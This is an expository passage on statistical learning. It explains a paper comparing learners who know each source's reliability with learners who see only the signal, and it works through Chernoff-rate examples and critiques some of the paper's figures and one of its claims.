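In the telephone model, the same unknown error rates affect every message, so more messages don't average them out. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder form of uncertainty, in which each signal comes from a new source drawn at random from a known distribution. A *source-aware* learner sees each signal and knows how reliable its source is, while a *source-blind* learner sees only the signal, as with an average rating on a shopping site.

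There are two states, L and H, and each signal is either L or H. A source's signal is correct with probability x in state L and y in state H. Immorlica and colleagues assume "no fake data", meaning that x + y is at least 1 for every source. A source may be useless, but an H signal is never evidence for L.

For the blind learner, only the average source matters. Let ε be the average of x + y − 1, which is 0 if the average source is useless and 1 if every source is always right. The urn has ε = 0.2.

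The advantage of knowing the sources is largest when a share ε of them always tell the truth and each of the rest says the same thing in both states. Suppose that one source in five is always right, two in five always say L and two in five always say H. The aware learner knows the state as soon as she meets a truthful source, so the probability that she still doesn't know it after n signals is 0.8ⁿ. For the blind learner, each signal is right with probability 0.6, like a ball from the urn. Starting from an even prior, the aware learner needs 18 signals to reduce the chance of a wrong bet to 1%, and the blind learner needs 133.

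In this example the aware learner's Chernoff information is −log(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. The blind learner's is −½·log(1 − ε²), or about ε²/2. Their ratio is

2·log(1 − ε) / log(1 − ε²),

or about 2/ε. For ε = 0.2 it is 10.9.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that no other mixture with the same ε gives a higher bound. They show that an aware learner always gains, or at least never loses, when the sources become more varied around the same average. One can therefore spread out any mixture until it contains only sources that are always right, always say L or always say H. The blind learner notices no difference. The formula gives 4.8 when the average source is right 75% of the time in each state and 101 when it is right 51% of the time. (The paper's own figures for these cases, 8 and 200, don't match its formula.)

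Learning without the sources therefore stays exponential, but its rate is lower by a factor of at most about 2/ε when ε is small. This holds for any one decision maker with finitely many actions and a unique best action in each state, once her sample is large enough. Immorlica and colleagues also claim that with this many extra signals the blind learner does at least as well in every decision problem. This stronger claim is false in the example above, and it doesn't follow from their proof, which bounds how many blind signals one aware signal can replace in every decision problem. In the example, the aware learner can become certain after one signal, and no fixed number of blind signals can replace that for someone who needs very strong evidence before she changes her action.

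Without the assumption of no fake data, the advantage of knowing the sources has no limit. If half the sources always tell the truth and half always give the wrong answer, the aware learner knows the state after one signal. The blind learner never learns anything, because to her every signal is a fair coin toss. If a quarter of the sources always give the wrong answer and the rest always tell the truth, the blind learner learns at an exponential rate of 0.144 per signal, but the aware learner still needs only one signal to be certain.
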